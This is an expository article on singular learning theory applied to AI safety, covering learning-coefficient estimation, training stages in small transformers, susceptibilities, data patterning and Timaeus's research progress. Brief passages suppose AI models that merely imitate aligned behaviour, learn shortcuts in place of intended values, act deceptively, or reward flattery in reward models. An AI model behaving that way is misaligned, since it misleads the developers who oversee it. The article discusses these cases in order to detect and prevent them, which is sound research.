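Poor settings can produce a wrong number that looks perfectly reasonable. Lau and colleagues describe the main problems.

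| Setting | If it is too low | If it is too high |
|---|---|---|
| Step size | The sampler does not spread out, and the estimate is too low | Numerical errors push the estimate up, or the calculation breaks down |
| Number of steps | The loss has not levelled off, and the estimate is too low | The calculation only takes longer |
| Pull towards w* | The sampler may escape to a region of lower loss, and the estimate can be negative | The samples reflect the pull more than the shape of the loss |

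They advise plotting the loss as the sampler runs, because even a slow upward drift can mean a serious underestimate. The settings also need to be retuned for each size of network.

The estimate also depends on the temperature. Later experiments on language models replaced n/log n with m/log m, where m is the number of examples in a batch. With m = 100, the factor is about 21.7, so an LLC of 72 would correspond to an average excess loss of 3.3 instead of 0.001. At that temperature, the sampler explores much worse versions of the network and measures the landscape at a much coarser scale. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) explains that other temperatures are used because the sampler behaves better in practice, and notes that Watanabe's theorem allows β to be any fixed multiple of 1/log n. But the theorem concerns the limit of unlimited data, and at realistic sizes,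 estimates made at different temperatures can't safely be compared.

These difficulties have persisted. The experiments in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) needed tuning just to keep the sampler numerically stable. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes that SGLD still has no guarantee of convergence, and that calibrating it can take a lot of work when the true coefficient is unknown. The paper's own algorithm finds the exact coefficient for any polynomial in two variables. These polynomials are much simpler than neural networks, but the algorithm could supply more known values for checking samplers.

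### Tests against known values

The best evidence for the estimator comes from deep networks without nonlinearities, the most realistic networks for which mathematicians have an exact formula for λ. Lau and colleagues generated such networks at random in six size classes, from about a thousand to about 100 million parameters, and completed 545 runs. The estimates closely followed the theoretical values across the whole range, both at the parameters that had generated the data and at parameters found by gradient descent. The agreement at the parameters found by gradient descent matters because only those are available in practice.

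For other networks, Lau and colleagues could only check whether the estimates were plausible. They trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum (which carries part of each training step over into the next). Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each led to better accuracy on new images and lower LLCs. The training loss fell to zero in most of these runs, so it could not have distinguished them. In a separate test, a network with 1,863,690 parameters that recognised handwritten digits had an LLC of around 1,000, whereas a regular model of that size would have a λ of about 930,000.

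Lau and colleagues agreed with Skalse that a low λ does not necessarily mean a simple function, and built a one-parameter model that favours a random lookup table over the identity function. They suspected that neural networks are different, because their parameters work more like source code than like a dial between two ready-made functions, but they did not prove it.

### Two kinds of transition in a toy model

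The proposal's first planned check was the toy model of superposition, a tiny network that has to store more features than it has dimensions. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) focuses on a version that compresses six inputs into two numbers and is trained to reconstruct them. Only one input is active at a time. The network represents each input as an arrow in the plane, and in its characteristic solutions the tips of the arrows form a regular polygon. The network stores five of the inputs when the polygon is a pentagon and all six when it is a hexagon.

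The model is small enough for exact calculation. The pentagon has a loss of 0.0687 and a λ of 7, and the hexagon has a loss of 0.0482 and a λ of 8.5. In the pentagon, the neglected input's arrow (two numbers) and bias (one number) can vary without affecting the loss. The hexagon fixes all three numbers, and each adds 1/2 to λ, which accounts for the difference of 1.5.

Watanabe's free energy formula, which describes a trade-off between accuracy and complexity, predicts that the posterior will switch from pentagons to hexagons at about 600 examples. Chen and colleagues drew samples from the posterior for datasets of different sizes, ten datasets per size, and sorted the samples by shape. The switch came between 600 and 700 examples. The formula holds exactly only in the limit of unlimited data, so checking it with a few hundred examples was a real test, though the model was very small.

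They then trained the same network by gradient descent on 1,000 examples. The loss fell in steps, with plateaus at the values they had calculated for various polygons. Each time the loss dropped, the estimated LLC rose, a pattern they called "opposing staircases". Gradient descent thus moved from crude, simple solutions to accurate, complex ones, just as the posterior does when the amount of data grows.

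However, gradient descent and the posterior did not go through the same sequence. Chen and colleagues never saw gradient descent jump from pentagon to hexagon, although the posterior had done so by 1,000 examples. They suggested that the jump might occur with a low probability at each step. Many of the changes they saw in training were between variants of a square. The loss is not analytic at the squares, so Watanabe's theorems do not directly apply there. At the most degenerate squares, the estimator returned negative values, though in the right order.

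Chen and colleagues therefore proposed that each transition in training has a corresponding transition of the posterior between the same two solutions, though a posterior transition need not have a counterpart in training. They called this the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. Their analysis supported it for all but two of the training transitions they observed and was inconclusive for those two.

### Are S-shaped loss curves phase transitions?

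The researchers who made the proposal announced Timaeus in October 2023, with Jesse Hoogland as executive director and Murfet's research programme as its agenda. They wrote in the announcement that the strongest critique they knew of was that nobody could yet tell how common phase transitions were in training. A commenter asked whether anyone had established that such transitions occur at all in networks other than toy models.

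The commenter accepted that loss curves often have an S shape, staying flat, falling quickly and then levelling off, but argued that a phase transition in physics changes which state has the lowest energy, and that an S-shaped curve can arise without such a change. The commenter thought it more likely that the shape arises because a useful mechanism often has several parts that help only in combination. Suppose a network outputs the product of two weights, which both start near zero, and the correct output is 1. While both weights are tiny, raising either one barely helps, so the loss hardly moves. As each weight grows, it makes the other more useful, and the loss falls quickly until the product approaches 1, without any competition between states.

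Murfet replied by distinguishing two kinds of transition. A Bayesian transition is the shift of the posterior that Watanabe's theory predicts. It is a phase transition in the physicist's sense if the posterior is treated as a physical system's distribution over its states. In a dynamical transition, one critical point of the loss, where the gradient is zero, influences a training run for a time, and then another does. The network with two weights undergoes a dynamical transition, since it starts near the critical point where both weights are zero. The commenter agreed, and asked people to say whether they meant an S-shaped curve or something more precise by "phase transition".

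According to Murfet, singular learning theory links dynamical and Bayesian transitions because critical points of the loss also determine which regions the posterior favours. A Bayesian transition may therefore underlie a given dynamical one. The new solution has a lower loss than the old one. If its λ were also lower, the two leading terms of the free energy would favour it at every amount of data, and the posterior would never switch to it from the old one. So with enough data, the main condition for a Bayesian transition is that λ goes up. Nobody can prove that λ goes up in a large network, but the estimator can provide evidence. Murfet said that researchers had not yet established Bayesian transitions outside toy models, but he was reasonably confident that they existed.

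### Stages in small transformers

The next experiments used transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, its attention heads fetch information from earlier positions. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a language model with two layers of attention heads and about three million parameters. They estimated its LLC throughout training and used plateaus, where the LLC curve briefly went flat, to divide training into five stages. They then looked for changes in the model that matched these stages.

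| Stage | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–900 | The model learned to predict the next token from the current one alone |
| 2 | 900–6,500 | It learned common sequences of three or four tokens, and began to use their positions |
| 3 | 6,500–8,500 | Some heads in the first layer came to attend to the previous token |
| 4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed in the second layer |
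| 5 | after 17,000 | The researchers identified no significant change |

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and helps the model predict whatever came next then. It relies on the heads from stage 3, which record what preceded each token. In one test passage, the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the model split "Dursley" into three tokens. After stage 4 it became better at completing the name when it had already appeared in the passage. This is a simple case of in-context learning, in which a model uses information from its input without changing its parameters.

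A second transformer, with about 50,000 parameters, had to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. Its training also had five stages. At first the model ignored the examples and always predicted zero, the best answer without them. Between 1,000 and 40,000 steps it learned to use them. From then until about 320,000 steps it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. Meanwhile, many of the weights in one of its last components shrank to zero. As with the first transformer, the researchers could identify no change in the fifth stage.

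Repeating each experiment with five different random starts gave similar stages, though the language model's stages varied more late in training. The LLC also detected changes that other measurements missed. In the regression model, standard measures of the loss's curvature revealed only one of the four boundaries.

The evidence has weaknesses, most of which Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge. The positions of the boundaries depend on how much one smooths the curve and how flat it must be to count as a plateau. Searching for changes that match a stage is an easier test than predicting them beforehand, and the researchers did not show that changes in degeneracy cause changes in structure. The LLC is also defined only at a local minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training is probably not at one. Hoogland and colleagues still got stable estimates by using a strong enough pull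 towards the starting point. But too strong a pull can hide the shape of the loss, and nobody had a theory of what the estimator measures away from a minimum.

The most awkward result for the theory was that the LLC sometimes fell while the loss on typical inputs was still improving. This happened in the third stage of the language model's training and in the third and fourth stages of the regression model's. These stages do not meet Murfet's condition, so the leading terms of the free energy formula do not imply a corresponding Bayesian transition. A fall in λ lowers the free energy, so the change is consistent with the formula, but the formula does not explain why the simpler solution came later. Hoogland and colleagues called a full account of these stages an open problem.

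### Measuring single attention heads

A single LLC for the whole network shows that something has changed, but not where. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) adapted the estimator to locate changes in the same kind of language model. To measure one attention head, they let the sampler move only that head's weights. They could also compute the loss on a different set of texts to see how much the head mattered for that kind of data.

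The heads had similar LLCs early in training and then diverged. When Wang and colleagues grouped the heads by the shapes of their LLC curves over all of training, the groups matched the heads' functions, which the researchers had determined separately. Heads that carried out a short procedure, such as induction, ended with low LLCs, while those that had memorised many specific token sequences ended with high ones. The final LLCs alone were not enough to sort the heads with confidence, which supports the case for studying how networks develop during training.

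Two induction heads had almost identical LLCs on ordinary text, but on computer code one had a clearly higher LLC, which suggested that it had specialised in patterns common in code. To check, Wang and colleagues disabled each head in turn and looked at which predictions worsened most. The predictions that worsened most without the higher-LLC head more often involved punctuation and special characters.

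The method also led Wang and colleagues to a previously undescribed circuit. Some heads in the first layer began by memorising simple sequences. Their LLCs, measured on text generated by a one-layer model, fell later in training, as if the heads were losing what they had memorised. The researchers suspected that these heads had begun to pass information to the second layer, where one head matches closing brackets to opening ones. When they cut that head off from the first-layer heads, it became worse at matching nested brackets, starting at about the point in training they expected. By the end of training, the cut hardly affected its matching of simple brackets.

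In these cases researchers used the LLC as a guide to where to look, then confirmed what was there with an established method. This is stronger evidence than the matching of stages, because they made some of their predictions before running the check. The evidence also does not depend on exact LLC values. Wang and colleagues said they could not guarantee those values for a transformer, but had reason to trust the estimates' ranking of the heads.

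### What the experiments settled

By early 2025 the commenter's objection had turned out to be partly right. Bayesian transitions exist in a neural network small enough to sample properly, and the free energy formula predicted almost correctly where one of them occurs. But the missing jump from pentagon to hexagon shows that they are not the same as sudden changes in training. In the transformers, nobody had sampled the posterior at different dataset sizes to see whether it switched. Rises in the LLC were consistent with Bayesian transitions, but the falls went against the original conjecture that most sudden changes in training are Bayesian transitions.

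One later experiment, in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) by Liam Carroll and colleagues, did fit the theory's usual direction. The transformers first learned a general method for solving regression problems, then replaced it with one that relies on memorised problems from their training data. The free energy formula allows for this if the memorised solution has a lower loss and a higher λ. The result also matters for safety, because a model that has learned the intended behaviour halfway through training may not keep it.

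The proposal's central assumption, that enough of the important structure forms in transitions, had not been settled. Hoogland and colleagues expected the LLC of a whole network to show only large changes, such as the start of in-context learning. In the discussion of the Timaeus announcement, one of Chen's co-authors had suggested that transitions come in a range of sizes, and that better tools would gradually reveal the smaller ones. The co-author also said the programme could fail if the changes that matter for alignment were all small, with no intermediate changes between them and the large, obvious ones. Measuring single heads was a step towards detecting smaller changes. But none of these experiments looked for a dangerous capability or an unintended value, and in the main language-model experiment the researchers already knew about induction heads from earlier work.

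It was also unclear whether anyone could detect a transition early enough to act. When a commenter on the original proposal asked about this, Murfet said that in the toy model a change seemed to show up in λ before it showed up in the loss. He did not know whether it would show up in λ as soon as the new structure began to form.

Vanessa Kosoy later reviewed the proposal and called it one of the most interesting alignment agendas, but she doubted that phase transitions should be at its centre. She would have centred it on generalisation, because people need to know whether a model's good behaviour will carry over to new situations. Researchers continued to study development after the dispute about transitions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists developmental interpretability as one of six orientations in research on the internal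 workings of AI models. Timaeus went on to measure how parts of a network respond to small changes in the data, and to work with models of more than a billion parameters.

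## What the research has produced for interpretability and alignment

By early 2025, Timaeus and its academic collaborators had reframed their programme around training data. They still studied how networks develop, but they now wanted to know how training data determine a model's later behaviour, and whether developers could use that knowledge to choose better data.

### From data to behaviour

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) describes a causal chain from training data to a network's behaviour. Patterns in the data shape the loss landscape (the loss as a function of the parameters), which guides training toward particular algorithms inside the network. Those algorithms determine how the network behaves on inputs that were not in its training data.

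Developers mostly try to align a model through its training data. They train it further on examples of good answers, or have people compare pairs of answers and train the model to produce the kind that people prefer. Hoogland (2025) points out in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* that these are the same techniques that make models more capable, applied to different data. If alignment in practice means choosing data, developers need to know how a given choice will affect the model, and at present they find out mostly by trial and error.

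Testing the finished model does not fill this gap. Two models can behave identically on all the training data but differently after release, for instance if one is only imitating an aligned model. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues therefore think developers must also know which algorithm the model has learned.

They use the free energy formula to argue that even perfect training data might not be enough. Suppose the intended behaviour has the lowest possible loss but a high learning coefficient, because human values are full of exceptions. A shortcut that gets most cases right has a slightly higher loss and a much lower coefficient. If the two differ by Δλ in learning coefficient and ΔL in loss, the posterior favours the shortcut, to leading order, for as long as

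n / log n < Δλ / ΔL

If the shortcut and the right behaviour had the losses and coefficients of the crude and finer solutions in the earlier example, a developer with 10,000 examples would get the shortcut, even though the data specified the right behaviour exactly.

This shows that such a failure is possible in Bayesian learning, though Hoogland acknowledged in his talk that a gap remains between Bayesian learning and real training. A preference for simplicity can also help, since the general method was the simpler solution in Liam Carroll's regression experiments. Researchers have to determine case by case whether simplicity favours the aligned solution, which is one reason to want measurements.

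Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also answer people who think trial and error will suffice. They reply that engineers improved steam engines by tinkering until higher pressures led to fatal accidents and safety came to depend on thermodynamics. Hoogland told the same story in his talk, starting with a boiler explosion that killed ten people in Norwich in 1817. But he said that the parliamentary inquiry that followed recommended wrought iron, safety valves and pressure tests, and that the theory came decades later. So the history also supports people who would put practical safeguards first. Others think the necessary understanding is out of reach, which Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues concede is "quite plausible".

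The two tasks in this research are to read a model's internal structure with methods based in statistics and to "write" that structure by designing the data the model learns from. Both become harder when a model learns by acting, because its actions change that data.

### How parts of a network respond to data

The main new tool for interpreting models is the susceptibility, which measures how a part of a model responds to a small change in the data distribution. In *Structural Inference* (2025), Baker, Wang and colleagues took the idea from physics, where magnetic susceptibility describes how strongly a material responds to a magnetic field.

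Suppose we replace a small share h of the training distribution with computer code. Let φ be the excess loss that results from varying one attention head's weights while the rest of the network stays fixed. The average of φ over the posterior, written ⟨φ⟩, is closely related to the head's own LLC. The head's susceptibility to code is the rate at which this average changes with h:

χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩/dh, at h = 0

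Nobody has to retrain the model to find this number. Adding the code changes the loss at each parameter setting w by hΔL(w), where ΔL is the loss on code minus the loss on ordinary text. The posterior weight of w is therefore multiplied by e^(−nβhΔL(w)), so settings that do relatively well on code gain weight. If those settings also tend to have a high φ, the average of φ rises. Differentiating gives

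χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

where Cov is the covariance over the posterior of the original model. The sampler that estimates the LLC can estimate this too.

The change in the data can be as small as extra weight on a single token in a single context. After subtracting each head's average over all tokens, a negative susceptibility then means that random changes to the head that harm the model overall also tend to make the token less likely, so the head is presumably helping to predict it. A positive susceptibility means that harmful changes make the token more likely, so the head was suppressing it.

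Baker and colleagues tried this on the three-million-parameter language model from the earlier work on stages of training. They took 20,000 tokens from each of several collections of text and measured the susceptibility of all 16 attention heads to each token. They then applied principal component analysis to these measurements to find the few patterns that account for most of the variation.

The first pattern accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. It was nearly the same in every attention head, and broadly separated the starts of words from their ends. The second pattern accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated the five heads of the induction circuit from the other eleven. The induction circuit continues sequences that have appeared before. Baker and colleagues found the same division in four independently trained copies of the model. A third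 pattern matched the heads that handle closing brackets, though less clearly.

The analysis used no information about what the heads do, so recovering the induction circuit is a real success. But researchers had already identified those heads by disabling them one at a time. In an unfamiliar model, it would be much harder to tell whether a pattern accounting for under 2% of the variation was important.

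Andrew Gordon and colleagues compared susceptibilities with sparse autoencoders, a popular interpretability tool that breaks a network's internal activity down into recognisable features. They grouped tokens by their susceptibilities in a language model with 14 million parameters, and half of the groups matched features that sparse autoencoders had found in a related model with 70 million. This is some evidence that both methods detect something real, but not that susceptibilities reveal more than sparse autoencoders do.

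### Tracing behaviour to training examples

A similar calculation can link one example to another. An influence function estimates how a model's behaviour, such as its loss on a test question, would change if a particular training example counted for slightly more. The classical formula is

influence = −∇φ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ

where φ is the quantity of interest, ℓ is the loss on the training example, and H is the Hessian, a matrix that records how the training loss curves in every direction. Inverting H amounts to dividing by those curvatures. In a degenerate network many of them are zero, so the formula breaks down. Engineers get round this by adding a small constant to the curvatures and using approximations to H.

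*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the classical influence function formula with −Cov(ℓ, φ), estimated by sampling near the trained parameters. This needs no matrix inversion, and in regular models it agrees with the classical formula to leading order.

They tested the new method by retraining an image classifier with about two million parameters on many random subsets of its data. A good method should predict how the classifier's loss on chosen images varies across subsets. The new method did about as well as EK-FAC, a leading approximation to the classical formula, and better than two other methods. It was slightly ahead of EK-FAC on smaller datasets and slightly behind on larger ones, although the second difference was within the margin of error. EK-FAC ran about five times faster than the new method.

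On a small language model, EK-FAC predicted the effects of retraining better than the new method did, which Kreer and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of sampling. On the largest language models they timed, the new method was about 100 times faster. That comparison used only 400 training sequences and 18 queries, which favours the new method because EK-FAC does a lot of computation up front that it can reuse across many queries. Retraining models of that size would have taken too much compute, so the comparison measured speed but not how well either method predicted the effects of retraining.

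This is one of the few direct comparisons between a tool derived from SLT and an established one, and the two were about equally accurate. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) also uses the method to track how the influence of examples changes during training, and *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses it to detect anomalies in a model's workings.

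### Patterning

If susceptibilities predict how a change in data will alter a model, it should be possible to start with the desired alteration and work out the data. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, set out to do this. They collect the susceptibilities in a matrix χ, with a row for each measured property of the model and a column for each kind of data. A small change dh in the mix of data then changes the measured properties by

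dμ = χ dh

The method uses a generalised inverse of χ to find the smallest change in the data mix, dh, that produces a desired change dμ. The more weakly a structure responds to data, the larger the change in the mix must be. If a structure doesn't respond to any of the available data, the method cannot change it.

They first targeted the induction circuit, using susceptibilities to find the tokens most closely tied to it. They then trained new models in which those tokens counted 0, 1, 2 or 4 times as much as usual towards the loss, with four models for each weighting. Induction heads almost never formed at zero weight, and they formed earlier at double and quadruple weight. Models with normal weighting usually had one induction head and sometimes two, whereas those with quadruple weighting often had three.

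The zero-weight result isn't very surprising, since a model is unlikely to learn to predict repeated sequences if training doesn't reward it for doing so. The more interesting result is that the measurements picked out suitable tokens without a definition of repetition. But Wang and Murfet did not include a comparison group in which a simple rule picked out repeated pairs of tokens, which would have taken far less compute. Measuring the susceptibilities took about 7.7 billion runs of the model on a sample, roughly 500 times the compute used to train it. Wang and Murfet expect that ratio to fall for larger models and with better methods. Removing the repeated sequences also had the side effect of changing how the model responded to word endings and numbers.

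The second experiment is the better evidence. It trains small transformers to judge whether a string of parentheses is correctly nested. The training data leave out every string that has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but nests them wrongly, such as `))((`. A model can get every training example right by checking the nesting or just by counting. Testing it on the omitted strings shows which rule it has learned, since only a model that checks nesting will reject them.

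Both rules achieve zero loss, so the free energy formula favours whichever has the lower learning coefficient. To promote one rule, Wang and Murfet looked for examples that would raise the other's coefficient. They measured susceptibilities to 1,024 strings, using three models that had learned to check nesting and three that had learned to count. The two kinds of string that stood out were "almost nested" strings, which are correct apart from two extra closing parentheses at the end, as in `(())))`, and "almost equal" strings, which have two more parentheses of one kind than the other. The first kind should make the nesting rule more complex, and the second the counting rule. Both rules reject both kinds, so adding them gives the model no information about which rule is right.

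Wang and Murfet generated thousands of extra strings of each kind and trained 100 new models on each dataset.

| Training data | Average share of wrongly nested test strings rejected |
|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% |
| With more "almost nested" strings | 0.4% |
| With more "almost equal" strings | 49.7% |

Both datasets moved the models in the predicted direction, and with the extra "almost nested" strings all 100 models learned to count. However, only one dataset worked for the predicted reason. The "almost nested" strings raised the LLC of the nesting solution and barely affected the LLC of the counting solution, as planned. The "almost equal" strings were supposed to raise the LLC of the counting solution, but they lowered it, and lowered the LLC of the nesting solution even more. Wang and Murfet had replaced 36,600 of the 100,000 incorrect strings in one dataset and 67,100 in the other,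 and they suggest that these changes may have been too large for a theory that describes infinitesimal changes.

The experiment nevertheless shows that people can influence which of two rules a model learns without using any training examples on which the rules disagree. Alignment would require this kind of control if a shortcut and the intended behaviour agreed on all the available data. But Wang and Murfet, who describe the uses for alignment as "prospective", already had models that followed each rule. A developer worried about deception would need an example of the deceptive solution, or some other way to recognise its structure.

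Eight months later, Wang, Elizabeth Donoway and Murfet took the method closer to a practical safety problem. *Patterning in Practice: Debiasing Reward Models with Susceptibilities* (2026) deals with reward models, which score answers in place of human judges during training. Such a model may learn to reward length or flattery because those are easier to detect than quality. The paper notes that the decomposition of susceptibilities into contributions from single examples carries over unchanged, since it requires only that the loss be an average over examples.

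### A check at a billion parameters

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (November 2026), Ji, Wang and Sun of the University of California, Los Angeles, tested whether SLT measurements pick out the parts of a large language model that matter for a task. They used Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters and 154 saved versions from different points in training. The task was to close nested brackets of several types in the right order, which the finished model did about 60% of the time.

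They first identified the relevant circuit without SLT, disabling and altering components to assign roles to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and other blocks. Removing the information about which brackets were still open cut accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random information of the same size hardly changed it. They then measured the shape of the loss around every component in every saved version of the model, and compared it with how much disabling that component changed the model's predictions.

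Their rank correlations can range from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. The figures for changes during training are medians over components, adjusted for the model's overall progress.

| Measurement compared with the effect of disabling a component | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| LLC estimate, finished model | 0.64 |
| The same, on natural text with brackets | 0.16 |
| Changes in total curvature during training | 0.51 |
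| Changes in the number of constrained directions, components outside the circuit | 0.47 |
| The same, components in the circuit | 0.09 |
| Changes in sensitivity to slightly rescaling the component's output | 0.97 |

The LLC estimates for the finished model agreed fairly well with the known mechanism on the artificial task. A component's total curvature also rose and fell with its importance during training, but this was mostly a model-wide trend. When Ji and colleagues compared each component's curvature with the typical component's importance instead of its own, the correlation was still 0.50.

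The number of constrained directions is the closest of these measures to what the learning coefficient is meant to capture. It was more specific to each component, but it largely missed the growth of the bracket circuit. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component gains influence by acting more strongly along directions that are already constrained. The learning coefficient is designed not to measure such changes of scale, which is a serious concern for anyone hoping to use it to monitor the growth of a dangerous capability.

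The measure that did best was also the simplest. It records how much the predictions change when a component's output is slightly rescaled, and it needs no SLT. Once Ji and colleagues took it into account, total curvature added almost nothing. The comparison slightly favored this measure, because disabling a component means rescaling its output to zero, so the effects of the two changes are bound to be similar. Even so, the simple measure is a strong alternative for finding which components matter.

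SLT could still have an advantage if it captured something beyond ordinary curvature. Ji and colleagues looked for this by calculating the next term in the expansion of the loss. When they kept the parameters close enough to the trained ones to preserve the model's predictions, the correction was typically about 0.03% of the estimate in the setting they report. It also followed a model-wide trend and did not distinguish particular components. They found weak evidence of extra information about pairs of components. A measure of the interaction between two components correlated at about 0.15 with the joint effect of disabling both, compared with 0.05 for control pairs.

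The study also casts doubt on the usual sampler. Ji and colleagues found that, with standard settings, the sampler moves each weight by several times its typical size and changes the model's predictions. When they kept it close enough to the trained parameters to prevent this, the samples reflected little except the pull towards those parameters. In February 2025 Timaeus had reported that a few hundred samples often gave consistent measurements even in large models, and that its main worries about scaling were over. But consistent measurements can still describe a region that contains quite different models.

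Avoiding the problem took a lot of measurement. Ji and colleagues examined 144 components in each of 154 saved versions of the model, or 22,176 cases. For each case, they evaluated the model at random displacements in 64 directions, six per direction, for a total of about 8.5 million altered models. They also sampled a panel of 33 components more heavily and calculated curvatures separately. Before any of this, they had to work out the circuit by hand. The work covered one model and one artificial task.

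### Timaeus's targets for 2025

In its February 2025 review, Timaeus set targets for the coming year, including two projects with the UK AI Security Institute. One would use SLT to tell whether a model passes a test by memorising or by generalising. The other would study the limits of compressing a model, which affect how easily someone could steal its weights.

| Target | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Safety improvements on frontier models, the most capable of the day, within 6 to 12 months | Missed |
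| Measurements on models with tens of billions of parameters in 2025 | Missed in published work |
| Test of memorising against generalising, by April 2025 | No result in Ji and colleagues' review of the field |
| Compression and weight theft, by April 2025 | Related theory published in October 2025 |
| Work on susceptibilities, around April 2025 | Met |
| Better ways to choose training data, in two years or more | Early results in January 2026, on small models |

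Timaeus's own researchers supply the evidence for the first verdict. Near the end of the twelve months, Wang and Murfet wrote that applying patterning to frontier models, and connecting it to safety outcomes, still needed work. Their language model had three million parameters. The reward-model study came seven months after the deadline, and a reward model is a training tool rather than a frontier model.

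The largest models in Ji and colleagues' review are a language model with 6.9 billion parameters and the reward model, with 9 billion. Timaeus had hoped to reach tens of billions, and possibly hundreds of billions. This was still progress, since its 2024 language-model experiments had mostly used models with three million parameters.

The outcome of the memorisation test is harder to judge. Ji and colleagues' review is short and mainly covers trained language models, so its omission of any result is only weak evidence that the project produced nothing. Carroll's experiments had separated the two kinds of solution in small regression models, but they came before the target and did not involve the tests used to assess language models. The compression project has a clearer counterpart in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, by Einar Urdshals and colleagues, which appeared six months after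 the target date and connects the learning coefficient with how briefly a model can be described.

Timaeus did better on the scientific targets than on the practical ones. It developed susceptibilities on time, and patterning about a year earlier than the review had suggested such methods might come. Other kinds of interpretability research face a similar gap between explaining models and making them safer. In a survey of research on models' internal mechanisms, Barez and colleagues write that it is unclear whether current approaches are suited to the serious failures that behavioural tests miss.

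## How mathematicians and physicists were recruited

Timaeus needed people who could read Watanabe's mathematics, and very few outside his own circle could. The theory's connection with AI safety began when Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, a doctoral student at University College London with a background in mathematics, emailed Murfet to ask how it might apply to alignment.

### How Murfet changed his mind

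Murfet missed the first email, but Gietelink Oldenziel persisted. Murfet then told him that he did not think singular learning theory was useful for alignment. Foundational work like Vanessa Kosoy's and Scott Garrabrant's made more immediate sense to him as a mathematician than other alignment research, but it seemed far from statistical learning theory, and he saw no way to apply what he knew to it.

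He had already moved some way from pure mathematics. He had spent most of his career on algebraic geometry and its links with string theory, and later worked on logic. He came to take deep learning seriously as science because of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, and a paper by Hestness and colleagues on how regularly neural networks improve with scale. Looking for mathematics he could bring to the subject, he opened Watanabe's book on algebraic geometry and statistics. He thought its claims could not possibly be true and put it away, but came back to it later.

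One of the two main reasons he gave Filan for changing his answer about alignment was a conflict between beliefs he had kept apart. He had read Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, on the difficulty of controlling intelligent machines, and thought the problem serious but not pressing, "because AI didn't work". Later he came to believe that AI would work. Gietelink Oldenziel's question made him put the two beliefs together.

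The other reason concerned why he did mathematics. He saw it as a collective human effort to understand the world, to which he could add a "little brick in the wall". If he proved a result, it might arrive decades earlier than it otherwise would. But if machines would soon do the same work in 20 seconds for five cents' worth of electricity, he would be giving up other things to bring the result forward by much less. He did not think it mattered much whether the machines were 10 or 30 years away, because mathematics is such a long-term project. The more he believed this, the harder he found it to continue his old research.

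A mathematician who enjoys hard problems for their own sake could share Murfet's expectation about machines and still carry on with mathematics, and one who did stop would not necessarily turn to alignment. Murfet also had to believe that his skills would be useful there. The change was smaller for him because he was already using geometry to study learning machines. Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, a former master's student who cared a lot about alignment, also helped to persuade him. Murfet's expectation soon looked reasonable. In June 2026 the founders of Resolution, including Murfet, cited the recent disproof of one of Paul Erdős's conjectures as a dramatic example of mathematical research by AI models.

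By mid-2023 Murfet had sketched the ideas behind developmental interpretability, which he developed with Gietelink Oldenziel, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and several of his students. He left academia in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus, according to MATS's *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*.

### Events, seminars and jobs

Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel introduced singular learning theory to alignment researchers in a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. With Murfet and van Wingerden, they then held a two-week summit in Berkeley. *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023* (Lin, 2023) announced free events from 19 June to 1 July. The first week consisted of tutorials on the theory and the related physics, streamed live from the Topos Institute, and the second week consisted of research talks.

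About 140 people attended the summit online and 40 in person, according to the team's funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support. The organisers recorded more than 30 hours of lectures, which people who came to the subject later could use as a course. Filan took a week off to attend after several people had mentioned the theory to him, and the recordings include his basic questions. The plan for developmental interpretability also came out of the summit, so some participants learned about the programme while its founders were still working it out.

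That September the group held a four-day workshop with collaborators at the University of Amsterdam, and in October it held a hackathon on developmental interpretability in Melbourne. In November Timaeus brought academics from Spain, the Netherlands, Australia and Japan to Oxford for a week-long conference. It spent two further days introducing senior researchers to long-term open problems in one part of its programme. It also planned online demo days where independent and junior AI safety researchers could present their work.

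At least one gathering led directly to new research. At a meeting in Wytham, near Oxford, Murfet and his student Will Troiani talked with specialists in linear logic. They came away with the idea that Bayesian learning might favour programs that tolerate errors over programs that are merely short. Murfet compared this to giving someone instructions, which are no use, however brief, if they are too fragile to carry out reliably.

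Between events, people met in online seminars and on a Discord server. Murfet had already founded metauni, an online learning community that had hosted hundreds of seminars, some of them about alignment. His first plan for applying SLT to alignment grew out of metauni.

Timaeus also published lists of projects and open problems, free software and introductory notebooks. When Filan asked what a newcomer could work on, Murfet suggested different problems for different backgrounds. A statistician could ask why the sampler used to estimate learning coefficients works as well as it does, a question Murfet had put to a conference on deep learning theory in Australia. Someone who knew machine learning could apply the existing measurements to new kinds of network. A mathematician could work out which changes to the measurements the theory permits, or study the singular fluctuation, which researchers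 had hardly used.

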